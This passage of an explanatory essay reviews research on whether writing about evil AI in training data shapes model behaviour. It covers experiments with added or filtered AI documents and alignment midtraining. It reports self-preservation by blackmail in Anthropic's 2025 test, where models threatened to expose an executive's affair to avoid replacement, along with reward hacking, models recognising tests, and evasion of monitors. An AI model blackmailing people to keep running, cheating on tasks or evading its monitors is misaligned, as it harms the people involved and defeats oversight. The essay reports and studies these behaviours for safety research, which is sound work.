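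It is also hard to tell which stories influence a model. When one model said it wanted to keep running, an analysis cited by Turner traced the statement to a script featuring HAL 9000. In the discussion under the post, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the next most influential text was about a man dying of thirst who is too weak to crawl away from a snake. A model could learn about self-preservation from stories about people, even if nobody had written about HAL.

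### Training models on good and bad AI

In the most direct test, Tice and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on filtered text. For others, they added invented articles, papers and stories in which AI systems behave either well or badly when a lot is at stake. These additions made up about 1% of the training text, or much less when the researchers added them only at the end of training.

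They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the system's own. The table gives the share of harmful choices before and after the training that turned the models into assistants.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
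|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AI added only at the end | 1% | 9% |

Removing most text about AI from the training data reduced the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31%, so existing writing does seem to have some effect. The filter removed news and technical papers as well as fiction, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from fiction. The filtered model still made harmful choices, which suggests that writing about AI is not the only cause. A model choosing at random would make the harmful choice 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect confusion more than a settled tendency to misbehave.

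The documents about bad AI had a less predictable effect. When the researchers added them throughout, the finished model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. When they added them at the end, the harm lasted. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to correct later.

Documents about good AI worked much better. They also helped on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, reducing harmful choices from 40% to 6% before assistant training. But the documents described the same sort of dilemma as the test. Looser fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a steadfast AI companion, was much less effective, perhaps because much of the text was plot and scenery.

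### What later training leaves behind

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of the documents Tice and colleagues had written, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

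On the two-choice questions, the model trained on documents about good AI still did best and the one trained on documents about bad AI did worst, though the gaps were smaller. In conversation tests, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On tasks such as coding problems that models could pass only by cheating, the three had about the same average score. OpenAI had no good explanation for why documents about bad AI sometimes helped. Perhaps training on accounts of any kind of misconduct makes it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later.

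This is the best evidence against the premise that such text changes what models do, though it comes from one model and one set of documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily later training can override the effect of such documents, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. Some models learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then gave both groups of models practice examples in which the two approaches led to the same choice.

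After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, one model followed it 90% of the time when its rules conflicted with profit. But when 164 of the model's 8,192 practice examples favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so anyone who only talked to it would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues did not use takeover stories, but if a few examples can override documents about good conduct, they can probably override frightening stories too. The stories would then matter mostly in situations that later training does not cover.

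### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic thinks Claude Opus 4 met such a situation in a 2025 test. The model, working at a fictional company, learned from emails that the person about to replace it was having an affair, and often threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek about 80%. Anthropic later blamed this behavior on online writing that depicts AI systems as evil and keen to preserve themselves, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

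The company's researchers gave a more careful account in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it did not prepare the model to act on its own through software. In their account, the model treated the test's instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and followed patterns it had learned for AI characters, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

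They also tried stories as a remedy, generating fiction about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was written to target blackmail, but 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct. A larger set that included other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories explained why a character acted as it did, which may be why they worked better than the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through further training with rewards.

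These results show that text can improve a model's behaviour, but they do not show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, since the text could correct the behaviour even if something else had caused it. A direct test, which Kutasov and colleagues do not report, would be to train a comparable model without the science fiction and see whether it still chose blackmail.

For another remedy, which used no stories, they trained Claude on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%. This supports their claim about a gap in safety training, regardless of what had filled that gap.

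### Rewards, goals and staged tests

Training with rewards is another possible cause. Kutasov and colleagues largely rejected it because models behaved better as the training went on. But their experiment used only tasks meant to make models harmless, so rewards for coding or other skills could still have contributed to the original problem.

Rewards and stories may also jointly shape a model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat on tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. When researchers changed one line of the instructions to make cheating acceptable, the models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the models had learned from earlier text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat weakened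 this association. If so, the rewards produced the cheating, and the earlier text influenced whether other misconduct accompanied it.

Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the problem. After it, the model behaved well in conversation but not in programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

A science fiction writer commenting on the Transformer article offered a simpler explanation: machines misbehave in fiction and in reality for the same reason. As Omohundro argued, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. Some of the blackmail transcripts fit this argument well. In one, the model reasoned that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that it could not do so once decommissioned. But the model could also have learned that reasoning from safety researchers' writing,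 so the transcript alone cannot show which explanation is right.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei doubts that theory can show AI systems will inevitably seek power. He thinks stories of rebellion could shape what models expect of themselves, and that a model might seek power because it has acquired the personality of a power-hungry character. He presents this as one of several possibilities. Another is that a model might conclude it is playing a video game it has to win.

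The design of the tests also affects the results. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* notes that when researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. The scenario also resembles a thriller, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

This makes Anthropic's reported success harder to judge. The company says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has chosen blackmail in testing. But Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results, according to its safety report (quoted in Willison, 2025). Haiku 4.5 had also been trained on similar scenarios. The later Claude Opus 4.5 had not, so its score of zero is better evidence of improvement.

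### Filtering, new stories and silence

Developers can choose what they train on, and the most obvious remedy is to filter out stories about dangerous AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering helped much less than adding examples of good conduct. It could also leave a model ignorant of dangers that researchers want its help with. Raemon, a commenter on Turner's post, wanted to use future AI systems to align more powerful ones and did not see how they could do this without knowing what might go wrong. Turner replied that the aim was to avoid training a model to expect deception of itself, not to hide the existence of deception.

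The case for filtering out descriptions of security measures is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that a model without this information would have to work out for itself how to evade its monitors, and might make mistakes that people could catch.

Developers could also label stories about AI as good or bad, so that a model learns about harmful machines without learning to imitate them. Others prefer to write new stories. *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems turn against people, suggested giving a model a million stories about AI behaving well, and one organisation received $5,000 to explore an AI fiction publishing house. Stories may not be necessary, though. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios led to broad improvements that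 persisted under pressure.

The most controversial remedy is for people to stop publishing warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with Turner's hypothesis but asked for a disclaimer that people must remain free to discuss how AI could go wrong. He feared that others would use the idea as "a sort of cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worried about AI. Turner at first thought a disclaimer would be too defensive, but then added one. He wrote that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among trillions of other tokens.

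Martin Randall, another commenter, argued that the warnings would have been a mistake only if human writing were safe to train on without them. Otherwise, Randall argued, they were harmless or useful. Randall added that even if the rest of human writing were safe, it was too late to keep the data clean once *2001: A Space Odyssey* had come out.

Companies also publish frightening accounts of their own models, perhaps for the publicity, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests. Asking critics to be quiet would not stop this, and it would leave the public more dependent on what the companies chose to disclose. It would also put the burden on the wrong people. Developers decide what their models learn from, whereas Čapek could not have known that a machine would one day learn from *R.U.R.*

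More limited restraint is easier to defend. *Consider keeping your threat models private* focuses on descriptions of new and severe dangers, which might give a model an idea it would not otherwise have. The Jones Foods case suggests that large collections of transcripts also need care. Anthropic now adds machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude them from training data while people can still read them.
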